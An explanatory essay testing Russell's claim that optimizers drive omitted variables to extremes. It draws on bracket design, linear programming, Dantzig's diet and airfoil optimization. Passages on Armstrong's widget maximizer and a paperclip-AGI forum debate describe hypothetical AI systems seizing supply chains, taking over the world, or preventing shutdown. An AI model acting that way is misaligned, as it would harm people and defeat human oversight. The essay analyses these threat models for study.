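# Why optimizers push unmodeled variables to extremes, with evidence from engineering design

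## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Optimization is the search for values of some variables that make a chosen number, called the objective, as large or as small as possible. Engineers use it to shape wings and size beams, and AI researchers use it to train neural networks. The objective rarely covers everything people care about. In *Of myths and moonshine*, published on Edge.org on 14 November 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them, where k is less than n. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He compared this to the old stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas, in which people get exactly what they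 ask for.

Russell was responding to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which argued that the mythology around AI does more damage than the algorithms. But Russell's claim applies equally well outside AI, for example to a program that shapes a wing. This is useful because engineers can measure what happened to the quantities the program ignored.

The words "often" and "unconstrained" both limit the claim. Suppose a program must make a metal bracket as light as possible and can also choose its color. If color has no effect on weight, minimizing weight doesn't push the color away from its starting value. But thinner walls make the bracket both lighter and more flexible, so a program that removes metal to save weight will tend to reduce stiffness too. "Often" allows for both cases. "Unconstrained" matters because a constraint limits how far a variable can move. If the designer requires that the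 bracket bend by no more than a millimeter, stiffness can fall only as far as that requirement allows, even though stiffness is still not part of the objective.

### A bracket made as light as possible

The remaining terms are easier to define with a real example. In June 2013, General Electric (GE) and GrabCAD, an online community of engineers, opened a public contest to redesign a titanium bracket that supports a jet engine while crews handle it. According to GE (2013), the original part weighed 2,033 grams and the winning design, by the Indonesian engineer M Arie Kurniawan, weighed 327 grams. The contest has the same parts as a problem given to an algorithm, but engineers drew the entries by hand, so it is not evidence about how algorithms behave.

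The objective is the number to make as large or as small as possible, in this case the bracket's mass. The design variables are the quantities the optimizer may change directly. MIT's *Introduction to Design Optimization* gives wing span and the number of engines as examples for an aircraft; for the bracket they would be wall thicknesses, rib widths and the like. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable design must meet. The rules in GrabCAD's *GE jet engine bracket challenge* contain several. The new part had to fit inside the outline of the old one, no wall could be thinner than 0.050 inches, and the part had to survive four loads, applied one at a time: 8,000 pounds straight up, 8,500 pounds horizontally, 9,500 pounds at 42 degrees from vertical, and a twist of 5,000 pound-inches. Written as a problem for an optimizer, with x standing for the list of design variables, this comes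 to:

- minimize m(x), the mass
- subject to sᵢ(x) ≤ 131,000 pounds per square inch for each load i = 1, 2, 3, 4
- and t(x) ≥ 0.050 inches, with the whole shape inside the original outline

Here sᵢ(x) is the highest stress anywhere in the part under load i, t(x) is the thickness of the thinnest wall, and 131,000 pounds per square inch is the contest's assumed value for the stress at which the alloy starts to deform permanently.

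The result of an optimization depends heavily on its constraints. One entrant suspected that others were treating the first round as a contest for weight alone, and remarked that in that case one might as well enter a shell at the minimum wall thickness and not worry about whether it would do the job. In their textbook *Engineering Design Optimization*, Martins and Ning point out that minimizing weight with no lower bound on thickness will lead to physically impossible negative thicknesses, because the formula gives these a negative weight. They warn that an optimizer "tends to exploit any weaknesses" in the formulation or the model. It does this without cunning, by keeping any change that improves the number, whether the improvement comes from a good idea or a mistake in the formula.

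The true objective is everything the designer wants, including the parts that are hard to write down. GE wanted a bracket that would hold an engine without breaking or warping, last for years, and print reliably on a 3D printer. A proxy objective is an incomplete or approximate stand-in for the true one. In this case it was the bracket's mass, minimized under the posted constraints. Martins and Ning warn that if the objective does not represent the designer's intent, it does not matter how precisely anyone computes the optimum.

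An omitted quantity, or unmodeled variable, is anything that matters to the designer but appears in neither the objective nor the constraints. Stiffness was one in this contest. GE described the task as making the bracket 30 percent lighter while preserving properties such as stiffness. Yet the posted requirements set no limit on how far the bracket could bend, and at least one entrant asked whether there was one. GE later praised the winning bracket for the best combination of stiffness and light weight. The judges could consider stiffness when they reviewed the designs, but an optimizer working only from the posted requirements would have had no such review.

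This example also shows that Russell's term "variables" is imprecise. It can mean quantities the optimizer sets directly, such as wall thickness, or quantities that follow from them, such as stiffness. The optimizer can change only the shape, which then determines the stiffness. Most of the omitted quantities that worry engineers are indirect in this way, so how far they move depends on how they are related to the design variables and how much those variables can change.

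Proxies can fail in several ways, and Russell's sentence directly covers just one, in which the objective depends on only some of the features that matter. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth calls this kind of objective a "subset proxy". Neth also describes proxies that include all the right features but weigh them wrongly, and proxies that measure something else entirely, chosen because it usually goes along with what people want. A department that counts publications as a measure of good research can have more than one of these faults.

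### A missing quality, a missing condition, a missing effect

People use "the objective left something out" for three different mistakes, and the bracket contest contains an example of each.

The designer may have left out a quality that matters. For the bracket, examples are stiffness and long-term durability. GrabCAD's rules left durability and suitability for printing to the judges of the second round. In wing design, the usual example is structural weight. A long, thin wing has low drag but needs a heavier structure, so a program that minimizes drag alone will tend to produce wings that are heavy or impossible to build.

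The designer may instead have included the right quality but checked it in too few operating conditions, the settings in which people will use the design. The contest constrained strength under four steady loads, none of which included vibration. But the bracket stays on the engine in flight, where it must withstand significant vibration, as GE (2013) noted when it announced the finalists. An early version of the requirements listed a dynamic load of six times the force of gravity, but GE withdrew it after contestants asked about it. Similarly, the objective for a wing includes drag, but only at the speed the designer specified.

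The remaining mistake is in the simulation. A designer can name the right quality and condition and still get a wrong number because the calculation omits some physical effect. GrabCAD told contestants to treat the pin and bolts as infinitely stiff, although real bolts deform under load. Because there was no standard for the strength of the printed alloy, contestants were also to assume that it matched an existing specification for the ordinary material. After a later contest for a different bracket, GrabCAD's *Behind the Scenes with Alcoa Fastening Systems* (2016) reported that the printed parts had deformed slightly, presumably from thermal stresses during printing. A simulation that only applies loads to the intended shape would miss this deformation.

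GE printed the ten finalists in its contest, all of which had passed a round of judging by simulation, and pulled on them in a testing machine. One failed. The simulation may have left out something important, but GE gave no cause, and a single failure could also have come from a poor print or a design with very little margin.

These mistakes are worth distinguishing because they need different checks and different repairs. To find a missing quality, the designer has to calculate something new about the finished design, such as how far it bends. A missing operating condition is easier to find, because the designer can rerun the same simulation at another speed or under another load. A missing physical effect is the hardest to find. Rerunning the simulation repeats the error, and adding terms to the objective does not help if the same faulty model computes them. Finding the effect requires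 a better model or a physical test.

The three kinds of omission overlap. Durability is a quality, but it depends on how often a load repeats, which is an operating condition, and on how cracks grow in printed metal, which is a physical effect that a simple stress calculation ignores. Still, each piece of evidence usually concerns mainly one kind of omission, and the kinds are examined separately below because a strong result for one is weak evidence about the others. Airfoils optimized for a single flight condition, some of which perform badly when that condition changes slightly, are evidence about missing conditions. Structures optimized as though their shape were perfect, and designs optimized against a flawed simulator, mostly concern missing physical effects. The AI evidence is largely about missing qualities, though a network that predicts human judgments can also be wrong in the way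 a simulator is.

### What counts as "extreme"

Russell's sentence also does not define "extreme." In the strictest sense, an extreme value is one at a limit, which may be physical, such as zero thickness, or set by the designer, such as 0.050 inches. Neth uses this sense when he calls a feature "minimized" only if it equals its lower bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also used it in 2020 when they proved that, in their model, omitted features end up at their minimum.

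*Design Optimized*, the website of the textbook *Principles of Optimal Design*, explains that optima often lie on a boundary because objectives are often monotonic, meaning that they keep improving as a variable moves in one direction. For example, making a wall thinner always reduces its mass. This partly supports Russell's "often", but the variables that reach a boundary for this reason are ones the objective depends on. An omitted quantity such as stiffness changes with them and may stop well short of any limit of its own. The boundary may also be arbitrary. Martins and Ning advise designers to reconsider any bound that a design variable reaches, because designers sometimes set bounds where nothing physical requires them.

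A looser sense of "extreme" is a value outside past experience. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong takes the word this way in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, where he writes that Russell's claim is "not immediately obvious". He thinks it likely to be true when the optimizer pushes its own variables to values that would not occur naturally. If an AI system that makes widgets need only make 15 of them, an ordinary way of running the factory will do, and there seems to be little reason to disturb anything else. Armstrong then finds a gap in this reassurance. Let v be the number of widgets, and let the system's score be −(v − 15)², which is highest at exactly 15. If v varies by chance, the expected score works out as

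E[−(v − 15)²] = −var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

Once the average is 15, the last term is zero but the variance term is not. The system can still improve its score by making the output steadier, for instance by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers, so even a modest target can reward extensive control. The algebra is sound, but it shows only that this incentive exists. Its strength depends on how many resources it takes to steady the output and on what else the system can do.

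Showing that a value is extreme in Armstrong's sense requires a record of earlier designs or ordinary behavior for comparison. An unusual value is not necessarily a fault. The winning bracket weighed 327 grams, which was far outside GE's experience with that part, as the contest intended.

Often, though, people who cite the claim mean only that the omitted quantity got worse. For example, Whalen, Beyene and Mueller (2021), in *SimJEB*, cleaned up and simulated 381 of the bracket entries, recording the mass of each and how far it moved under load. Solid, blocky brackets tended to be heavy and stiff, while brackets made of slender beams were generally lighter and bent more. Nothing here is at a limit, and the slender brackets are not strange, just less stiff. Some designs were both heavier and more flexible than others in the collection, so an engineer starting from one of those could save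 weight and gain stiffness together. A lighter bracket has to be more flexible only among the best designs, where no other bracket is better on both counts.

Showing that an omitted quantity got worse requires measuring it before and after optimization, and the result can depend on the baseline chosen. The comparison is also a poor guide to how much harm was done. A wall at the thinnest printable size may be safe if the bracket holds, while a moderate loss of stiffness, far from any limit, can make a part useless.

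## When an omitted quantity is driven to its limit and when it is left alone

An optimizer pushes an omitted quantity only when something links that quantity to the objective. Nothing links the bracket's color to the objective, so the optimizer leaves it alone. The link can be a shared resource, such as money or metal, a physical law, like the one that makes a thin beam bend more than a thick one, or a side effect, as when a factory that produces more goods also produces more smoke.

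### Four small problems

In each of these problems the objective depends only on x, and y is an omitted quantity that cannot go below zero.

| Name | Problem | Best x | What happens to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | maximize x, with 2x + y ≤ 10 | 5 | falls to 0 |
| Separate limit | maximize x, with x ≤ 5 | 5 | can be anything |
| Side effect | maximize x, with x ≤ 5 and y = 2x | 5 | rises to 10 |
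| Peaked objective | maximize x(6 − x), with x + y ≤ 10 | 3 | can be anything from 0 to 7 |

In the shared-budget problem, suppose the optimizer starts at x = 2 and y = 6, which uses all 10 units. Cutting y by one unit frees enough budget for another half unit of x. The optimizer keeps cutting y until y reaches 0 and x reaches 5.

Holmstrom and Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied the same trade-off in a production worker who uses a machine and is also supposed to maintain it. Their model mostly treats the worker's costs as depending only on total attention across all tasks, so attention is the shared budget. Paying by the piece can then lead to poor maintenance. But if the employer can separate maintenance from production, for instance by giving it to someone else, the problem shrinks or disappears, even though the piece rate still ignores maintenance. The shared budget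 has become a separate limit, so x stops at 5 whatever y is, and an optimizer that makes only changes that raise x has no reason to touch y.

The side-effect problem pushes y up instead of down. George Dantzig, who developed the standard algorithm for such problems in 1947, ran into a real case a few years later when his doctor told him to lose weight. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) retells the story from Dantzig's essay. He used a computer to choose among more than 500 foods, with a limit of 1,500 calories a day, so as to maximize the feeling of fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar because his source wrongly listed vinegar as containing no water.

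After Dantzig removed vinegar, the program's diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. This time the fault was in the model rather than the data. Each cube added dry weight, which the objective rewarded, and salt, which appeared in neither the objective nor the constraints. Dantzig tried four cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig then capped the cubes at three a day, and the next diet included two pounds of bran.

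In the peaked problem, x and y share a budget again, but the objective peaks at 9 when x = 3 and falls to 8 at x = 2 or x = 4. Once x reaches 3, allocating any of the other 7 units to it would lower the objective. If y starts at 9, it falls by 2 as x rises from 1 to 3, and then stays at 7. If the budget were only 2 units, x could never reach 3, and y would fall to 0 just as it does when the objective is x itself.

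### Shadow prices

Anstee's *Proof of Marginal Values* defines the shadow price of a resource as approximately how much the best value of the objective changes per unit change in the amount available, for small changes. In the shared-budget problem, raising the limit from 10 to 11 lets x rise from 5 to 5.5, so the shadow price is 0.5.

This gives a general way to work out what will happen to y. LINDO Systems' *Analyzing Solutions*, a textbook chapter from a maker of optimization software, gives the cost of forcing one unit of an unused activity into a solution as

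r = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … − c

where aᵢ is the amount of resource i that one unit uses, pᵢ is that resource's shadow price, and c is what the unit contributes to the objective. The chapter's example is a manufacturer that could add a video recorder to its product line. Each recorder would earn $47. It would also use one unit of production capacity, with a shadow price of $5, and three hours of labor at $15 an hour, for a total of $50. Making one would therefore lower profit by $3, and the best plan makes none.

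For an omitted quantity, c is zero by definition, so only the resource charges remain. If y uses anything with a positive price, r is positive and the optimizer reduces y. If y uses nothing scarce, r is zero and the objective does not determine y. If y supplies a scarce resource, r is negative and the optimizer increases y. The side-effect problem doesn't need this calculation, because x determines y and the optimizer cannot change y separately.

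An extra unit of a resource can stop being valuable once there is enough of it. In the same example, an extra hour of labor is worth $20 when the firm has fewer than 60 hours, $15 from 60 to 160 hours, $13.50 from 160 to 280, and nothing after that, because the firm has no use for more. Suppose the firm's owner also cares about staff training but leaves it out of the profit objective. If the firm had 120 hours of labor, an hour of training would cost $15 of profit, so an optimizer would cut it. At 300 hours, the training would cost nothing. In the peaked problem, the shadow price likewise falls from 2 at a budget of 2 units to zero once the budget reaches 3.

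### Why linear problems end in corners

A problem is linear when the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the variables. The allowed values then form a region with flat sides, and if that region is bounded, the objective reaches its best value at a corner. For the shared budget, the region is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 10), and x is largest at (5, 0).

A very weak coupling can therefore affect y as much as a strong one. If the constraint were 2x + 0.01y ≤ 10, giving up a unit of y would add only 0.005 units of x. The optimizer would still reduce y to zero, because every reduction in y increases x and losing y carries no penalty, however little is left. A person who cared even a little about y would probably stop much earlier.

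The diet problem that Dantzig adapted shows this with real prices. In 1945 the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest combination of 77 foods that would meet nine nutritional requirements. A corner solution to such a problem uses at most as many foods as there are requirements, so it leaves out at least 68 of the 77. Stigler had no exact method, but his answer at 1939 prices used only five foods: wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. As Conversable Economist recounts, nine clerks with desk calculators later took about 120 person-days to find the true minimum of $39.69 a year, only 24 cents below Stigler's figure. Professional dietitians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much because they allowed for taste and variety. Stigler pointed out that a slightly higher budget would buy much more variety, and that nobody recommended his diet. Because variety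 added even a little to the cost, minimizing cost removed nearly all of it.

An optimizer can also return an extreme value of y when that value doesn't improve the objective. Suppose the separate-limit problem also limited y to between 0 and 10. Every point with x = 5 would be equally good, but Dantzig's simplex algorithm moves from corner to corner, so it would report y = 0 or y = 10. To check whether the extreme value improves the objective, an engineer can fix y at a moderate value, rerun the optimization and see whether the objective gets worse. This check also matters for airfoils, where small bumps in the surface may hardly affect drag at the one speed the optimizer considers.

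### A proof that omitted attributes reach their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of the shared-budget result. They describe the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and a person always prefers more of each. A robot optimizes a proxy objective that depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. Their Theorem 1 rests on these assumptions:

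- A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, including the omitted ones.
- Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.
- The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute it includes.
- The robot eventually pushes the proxy as high as possible, and the world converges to some final state s*.

The conclusion is that every omitted attribute k ends at its lower bound, so s*ₖ = bₖ.

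To prove this by an exchange argument, suppose some omitted attribute k is above its lower bound at s*, the state with the highest possible proxy value. Lowering k by a small amount ε leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy doesn't depend on k, but reduces the cost, because C is strictly increasing. Since C is also continuous, some attribute j that the proxy does include can then be raised by a small amount δ without breaking the limit. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy value than s*, which is a contradiction, so every omitted attribute must be at its lower bound at s*.

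For the shared budget, C = 2x + y − 10. Suppose the robot stopped at x = 4 and y = 2, where C = 0. Lowering y to 1 would reduce C to −1, leaving room to raise x to 4.5, so the robot had not finished optimizing.

The separate-limit problem violates the first assumption because its cost, x − 5, does not increase with y. Lowering y therefore does not allow a larger x. The theorem does not predict what happens to y in this case, and an optimizer could reduce y to its minimum without lowering the proxy. For a later result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out such waste by also assuming that the robot is "efficient", meaning that it makes no change it could avoid without lowering the proxy. An efficient robot would leave y where it started.

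The peaked problem satisfies the assumption about cost, since x + y − 10 increases with both variables, but it fails the requirement that the proxy be strictly increasing. At x = 3 and y = 7, the robot has used its whole budget. It could lower y to 6 and raise x to 4, but its score would drop from 9 to 8.

Convergence also matters. Suppose the robot maximizes x and the only limit is y ≤ 1 + e^(−x). Written as a cost, y − 1 − e^(−x) is strictly increasing in both variables, so the first assumption holds. But x can grow forever while y stays at 1, so the state never converges, and the robot never has to reduce y to zero to keep increasing x.

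The assumption of increasing cost also requires that lowering an omitted attribute keep freeing resources all the way to the attribute's lower bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the sum of the squares of the four attributes cannot exceed 100. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the system reduces diversity and well-being to zero. If well-being could fall to −5, the system would still stop at zero, above the lower bound, because going below zero would use up capacity again (the square of −5 is 25).

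So the theorem assumes, through C, that omitted quantities are coupled to objectives, and then derives how far they fall. The assumption is often reasonable for mass, money or attention, at least while the resource is scarce. It is much less obvious that everything people care about competes for one resource with whatever a system is maximizing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", since whether reaching the minimum does harm depends on how bad the minimum is.

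### Objectives that a system can satisfy

The peaked problem is a simple form of Armstrong's doubt about Russell's claim. Armstrong imagined an AI system choosing among ways to make widgets. Conventional methods would yield 10, efficient ones 15, and new inventions 30. Dominating the world's widget industry would yield 10,000, and taking over the world and devoting the universe to widget production would yield 10⁶⁰. A system that maximizes widgets favors the last option, while a system with a target of exactly 15 could just run an efficient factory.

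His reply, that chance variation rewards control even when the target is modest, applies to the peaked problem too. Because x(6 − x) equals 9 − (x − 3)², the expected score is

9 − var(x) − (E[x] − 3)²

Suppose the variance of x is 4, and spending z units of the shared budget on spare capacity reduces it to 4/(1 + z). With the average of x held at 3, that leaves 7 units for y and z. The expected score is 5 with no spare capacity. Each unit of z raises that score, so the system spends all 7 on spare capacity and the expected score rises to 8.5. This drives y to its limit of zero, although the same objective left y alone when x was certain.

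But the first unit of spare capacity adds 2 points to the score, and the seventh adds only about 0.07. If each unit of z also subtracted one point, for example because the objective counts upkeep on spare machines, the system would add one unit and stop, and y could be anything up to 6. Taking over supply chains, let alone the world, would be worthwhile for the system only if control required few resources or the objective ignored most of the resources it required.

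Changing the formula does not necessarily remove the problem. Armstrong notes that the problem does not depend on the square, since a function that peaks at 15 has to curve downward near the peak, and that curve penalizes variation. A designer could flatten the top so that any x from 2 to 4 scores the same. Variation within that range would then not affect the score. The system would still gain from keeping x steady if x sometimes fell outside the range, but the gain would shrink as that became rarer.

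### An optimizer that does not know its environment

*AGI is likely to be cautious*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level or greater ability), raises a different objection, that Russell's claim assumes a perfectly known environment. The author imagines a very capable system whose goal is to make paperclips. Before committing the solar system's resources to a plan, the system might consider that unknown physics could make the plan a poor one, or that a distant adversary could detect its power use and destroy it. The author expects many such systems to avoid setting omitted variables to extreme values, particularly when they could not undo the change, and to spend most of their effort on learning.

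One commenter objected that the post gave no reason why caution would be the best policy and did not consider whether gathering information would itself push variables to extremes. Another gave the example of a system looking for dangers in distant parts of the universe. It might try to build a far larger telescope from a good part of Earth's resources, and it would try to make sure nobody could shut it down in the meantime. The same commenter pointed out that any course of action can be justified by imagining a watcher who punishes all the others.

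The author answered that ordinary optimization theory lets a program try any value of x regardless of what it tried before, whereas in the real world some states are impossible to leave. If Earth fell into a black hole, no later decision could bring it back. A system in such a world does better if it models its surroundings and keeps its options open. This is a good reason to value reversibility. The author admitted that the further claim, that extreme values are more often irreversible than moderate ones, was speculative, and ended up treating reversibility as the real point.

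In the shared-budget problem, suppose the optimizer cannot restore y once it is gone, and assigns probability p to each unit of y later turning out to be worth 10 units of x. It then maximizes x + 10py. Keeping a unit of y still means giving up half a unit of x, so the optimizer keeps y only if p is above 5 percent. At 1 percent, y falls to zero as before. At 10 percent, the optimizer goes to the opposite extreme, keeping the whole budget as y and making no x. Uncertainty leads to a moderate value of y only under some further condition, for example if each additional unit held in reserve is worth less than the one before.

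In this example the optimizer keeps y because y may help it get more x, regardless of what people want from y. If a reserve that takes fewer resources would serve equally well, the optimizer can give up y. The post concedes a similar point about people, that a cautious system might store human DNA as insurance so that eliminating humanity would not count as irreversible. It suggests that caution probably doesn't make human survival more likely and would mainly delay the system's turn to making paperclips on a vast scale.

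A formal model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the objection some support, though for a different reason. Under the paper's conditions, a policy chosen without any information about the environment is useless but harmless. For example, a coding agent that acts at random on the software for an energy grid will probably cause only minor problems, because it would need considerable skill even to get a change accepted. Catastrophe in the model comes from an agent that chooses its policy with knowledge of the true environment. Ignorance protects people in the model because it makes the agent incompetent, whereas the forum post relies on a competent agent choosing to hold back. The model does not settle how a highly capable agent would behave if it were still unsure of important facts. It does suggest that protection based on ignorance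 would weaken as the agent learned more, and the post expects a cautious system to start by learning.

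## Airfoils optimized for one flight condition

An airfoil is the front-to-back cross-section of a wing. An optimizer can change its shape in dozens of ways to minimize drag in one flight condition. This objective does not include thickness, twisting loads or drag in any other condition.

### Lift, drag, bubbles and shocks

Lift is the part of the air's force that acts at right angles to the direction of flight, and drag is the part that acts against the motion. To compare airfoils of different sizes at different speeds, engineers use coefficients:

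- lift coefficient = L / (½ρV²c)
- drag coefficient = D / (½ρV²c)

Here L and D are the lift and drag on a strip of wing one unit wide, ρ is the air density, V is the speed, and c is the chord, the distance from the front edge of the airfoil to the back. In level flight lift equals weight, so an aircraft that slows down must fly at a higher lift coefficient. A drag polar plots drag coefficient against lift coefficient and shows how an airfoil performs over the whole range of lift coefficients an aircraft needs. Single-point optimization uses only one point on that curve.

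The separation bubble is one source of drag on slow or small wings. Near the front of the wing, the air closest to the surface flows in smooth layers. Further back, the pressure rises and slows this air. If the pressure rises steeply enough, as *Bursting and reformation cycle of the laminar separation bubble* (2018) explains, the smooth layer detaches from the surface. It then becomes turbulent, which mixes faster air down toward the wing, and the flow reattaches. This leaves a thin pocket of slow air, the bubble, and the mixing adds drag. Small changes in lift can alter the flow abruptly. *NeuralFoil* (2025), which presents a neural network for predicting airfoil performance, gives an example from a high-altitude aircraft. At one combination of size and speed, the flow separates and never reattaches just below a lift coefficient of about 1.0, but forms a bubble and reattaches just above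 it.

On faster aircraft, air speeds up as it passes over the wing and can exceed the speed of sound even when the aircraft is flying at Mach 0.7, or 0.7 times the speed of sound. Mason (2006), in *Transonic Aerodynamics of Airfoils and Wings*, explains that this air usually slows down again through a shock wave, an abrupt rise in pressure. The shock produces wave drag and also thickens the layer of slow air behind it, which adds more drag. On a standard symmetric airfoil, the NACA 0012, Mason's calculations show a fairly weak shock at Mach 0.70 and a much stronger one, further back, at Mach 0.75.

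A bubble therefore moves when lift changes, and a shock moves when speed changes. An optimizer given only one flight condition can fit the surface closely to a bubble or shock that will be somewhere else under other conditions.

### An airfoil too thin to build

Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, began with the DAE-11, an airfoil he had designed by traditional methods in 1987 for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. His program changed the airfoil by adding sine waves to its surface. With s running from 0 to 1 along the upper or lower side, the surface moved in or out by

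G₁ sin(πs) + (G₂/2) sin(2πs) + (G₃/3) sin(3πs) + …

The amplitudes G₁, G₂ and so on were the design variables. Each added wave is narrower than the last, so more design variables allow finer features.

In the first run, Drela minimized drag by varying 40 amplitudes, with only the lift coefficient fixed, at 1.25. The trailing edge soon folded inward, and the section became too thin to build. Drela wrote that he had entirely expected this. No constraint reserved room for a spar, the beam that carries the load along a wing. After several attempts, he settled on five additional constraints, each set to the DAE-11's value.

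| Constraint | Value | What it prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness one third of the way back | 12.8% of chord | a section too thin for the spar |
| Thickness near the trailing edge | 1.4% of chord | a rear section too thin to build |
| Angle of the trailing edge | 6.25° | a trailing edge that folds inward |
| Angle of the leading edge | 180° | a sharp, chisel-like nose |
| Pitching moment coefficient | −0.133 | a strong nose-down twist |

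The pitching moment is the tendency of the air to rotate the wing nose-up or nose-down, with negative values meaning nose-down. It is the clearest example here of the variable omitted from the objective in Russell's claim. When Drela left it unconstrained, the program made it strongly negative, and a strongly negative moment greatly increases the structural weight of a human-powered aircraft's wing. Neither pitching moment nor weight appeared in the objective, but the shapes that lowered drag also twisted the wing more.

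Drela does not explain this link for the DAE-11. Mason describes a similar link for faster wings, where curving the rear of the airfoil downward produces lift without a strong shock but can also create a large pitching moment. When Drela later optimized a faster airfoil at four speeds without constraining the pitching moment, the moment again became more negative. He fixed the pitching moment for the DAE-11, so those results show a strong push in one direction but not how far the moment would have moved without the constraint.

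Engineers still need similar constraints. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test problems for aerodynamic optimizers, includes a task that maximizes the ratio of lift to drag in one flight condition. The task has the same two thickness values, now as minimums, and the same limit on nose-down pitching moment. Fazliani and colleagues report that without these constraints, optimizers converged on meaningless shapes with predicted ratios of 400 to 700, and that the pitching moment in particular exceeded its limit. However, the task uses the network from *NeuralFoil* to predict lift and drag, and that network was unreliable for such thin, highly curved shapes. Drela's run is therefore better evidence that the trade-off is physical, because his program solved equations for the flow directly.

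Optimizers do not always thin a wing until it is impossible to build. Hicks, Murman and Vanderplaats (1974), in *An Assessment of Airfoil Design by Numerical Optimization*, minimized drag on a symmetric airfoil producing no lift at Mach 0.8. With no lower limit on the airfoil's volume, their program thinned it until wave drag was about zero and then stopped. Their calculation ignored friction, so further thinning could not improve the score, and the shadow price of thickness had fallen to zero, as in the peaked problem above. Drela's calculation included friction and the slow air near the surface, which may be why thinning kept improving the score there.

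### A bump that works at one lift coefficient

With the five constraints, Drela optimized the DAE-11 again using 5, 10, 20 and 40 degrees of freedom, not counting those needed to satisfy the constraints. The drag coefficient and the shape converged as the number rose, which suggests that the 40-variable airfoil was close to the optimum for the problem he had posed, at least among nearby shapes. Drela gives the drag reduction as 13 percent. However, the coefficients printed in his text, 0.0994 before and 0.0836 after, give a reduction of 16 percent. They are also about ten times the values on his graph, so at least one of the figures must be a misprint.

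Drela then calculated drag at other lift coefficients. With each increase in the degrees of freedom, the new airfoil beat the original over a narrower range. With 40 degrees of freedom, the polar had a sharp point at the design lift coefficient, and the useful range had shrunk almost to nothing. Drela expected the airfoil to operate at lift coefficients from 1.0 to 1.5. At constant weight, speed varies as one over the square root of the lift coefficient, so this range corresponds to a speed difference of only about 22 percent. He judged that the "optimized" airfoils became considerably worse in practice as their degrees of freedom increased.

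The cause is a small bump on the surface. At a lift coefficient of 1.25, the bump fills the space where the separation bubble forms, so the flow reattaches with less mixing and less drag. At lower lift, the air is still flowing smoothly when it reaches the bump, where it separates and forms a larger bubble than it would without the bump. At higher lift, turbulence starts ahead of the bump and moves forward much faster than usual. Friction rises, the slow layer of air near the surface thickens, and the wing soon stalls as the flow breaks away and lift falls.

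The sine waves help explain why more degrees of freedom made this worse. A few waves can form only broad bumps, which match the bubble roughly. Adding narrower waves allows a closer fit at one lift coefficient but makes the bump more sensitive to movement of the bubble. When Drela optimized for two and then six lift coefficients, the airfoils had two and six bumps, which strongly supports this explanation.

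The extra drag at other lift coefficients was thus a side effect of the bump, and the optimizer was not pushing it toward a limit. This drag stopped growing when the bump had the best shape for the chosen condition.

Drela also argues that because poor airfoils vastly outnumber good ones, a program that ignores a flight condition will probably produce an airfoil that performs badly in it. This is especially likely when the designer has already adjusted the starting airfoil for the ignored conditions, as Drela had with the DAE-11.

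Drela blamed the way the problem was stated and said the optimization technique had given the right answer. The results support him, because a more thorough search improved the score but made the airfoil worse. If the search had been failing, searching more thoroughly should have improved the airfoil too. Drela also stressed that the shortcoming was not at all obvious at the outset, even after he had worked out realistic constraints by trial and error. These results all come from calculations, and he reports no wind-tunnel tests of the optimized shapes.

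### Lower drag at Mach 0.74

Drela's second example was the RAE 2822, a well-known airfoil for flight near the speed of sound. He started at Mach 0.74 with a lift coefficient of 0.733, where shock waves were already adding drag, so he expected a significant improvement.

In the first run, Drela constrained the angles at the two edges and the thickness at one position, 35 percent of the way back. Drag fell by 40 percent, and the thickness at that position stayed at 12.06 percent of the chord, as required. But the program thinned the airfoil elsewhere, which considerably reduced its average thickness over the spar box, a hollow beam that usually takes up much of the chord in a jet transport. Drela had used thickness at one point as a proxy for the strength of the whole box.

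He replaced it with a constraint on strain, which measures how much a material stretches. For a simple box with flat skins a height h apart, the strain under a given bending load is proportional to 1/h, so halving the height doubles the strain. Drela fixed the root-mean-square strain over the box, which in effect preserved its average thickness. Drag still fell by 37 percent, from 0.0178 to 0.0112, so the constraint gave up little of the improvement. However, the new airfoil had another problem that Drela had not foreseen. Its lower surface had a deep hollow in front of the box, which might not be practical to build.

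The airfoil with 37 percent less drag had no shock wave at Mach 0.74, because a slight bump near the middle of its upper surface slowed the supersonic air gradually. But the surface in front of the bump was flatter than on the original airfoil. At lower Mach numbers, the air accelerated strongly there and then passed through a strong shock, which made drag considerably higher than the original's. Above Mach 0.74, the air accelerated past the bump into another strong shock, and drag rose rapidly. Drela called the 37 percent reduction partially illusory, although the benefit held over a wider range of conditions than it did on the DAE-11.

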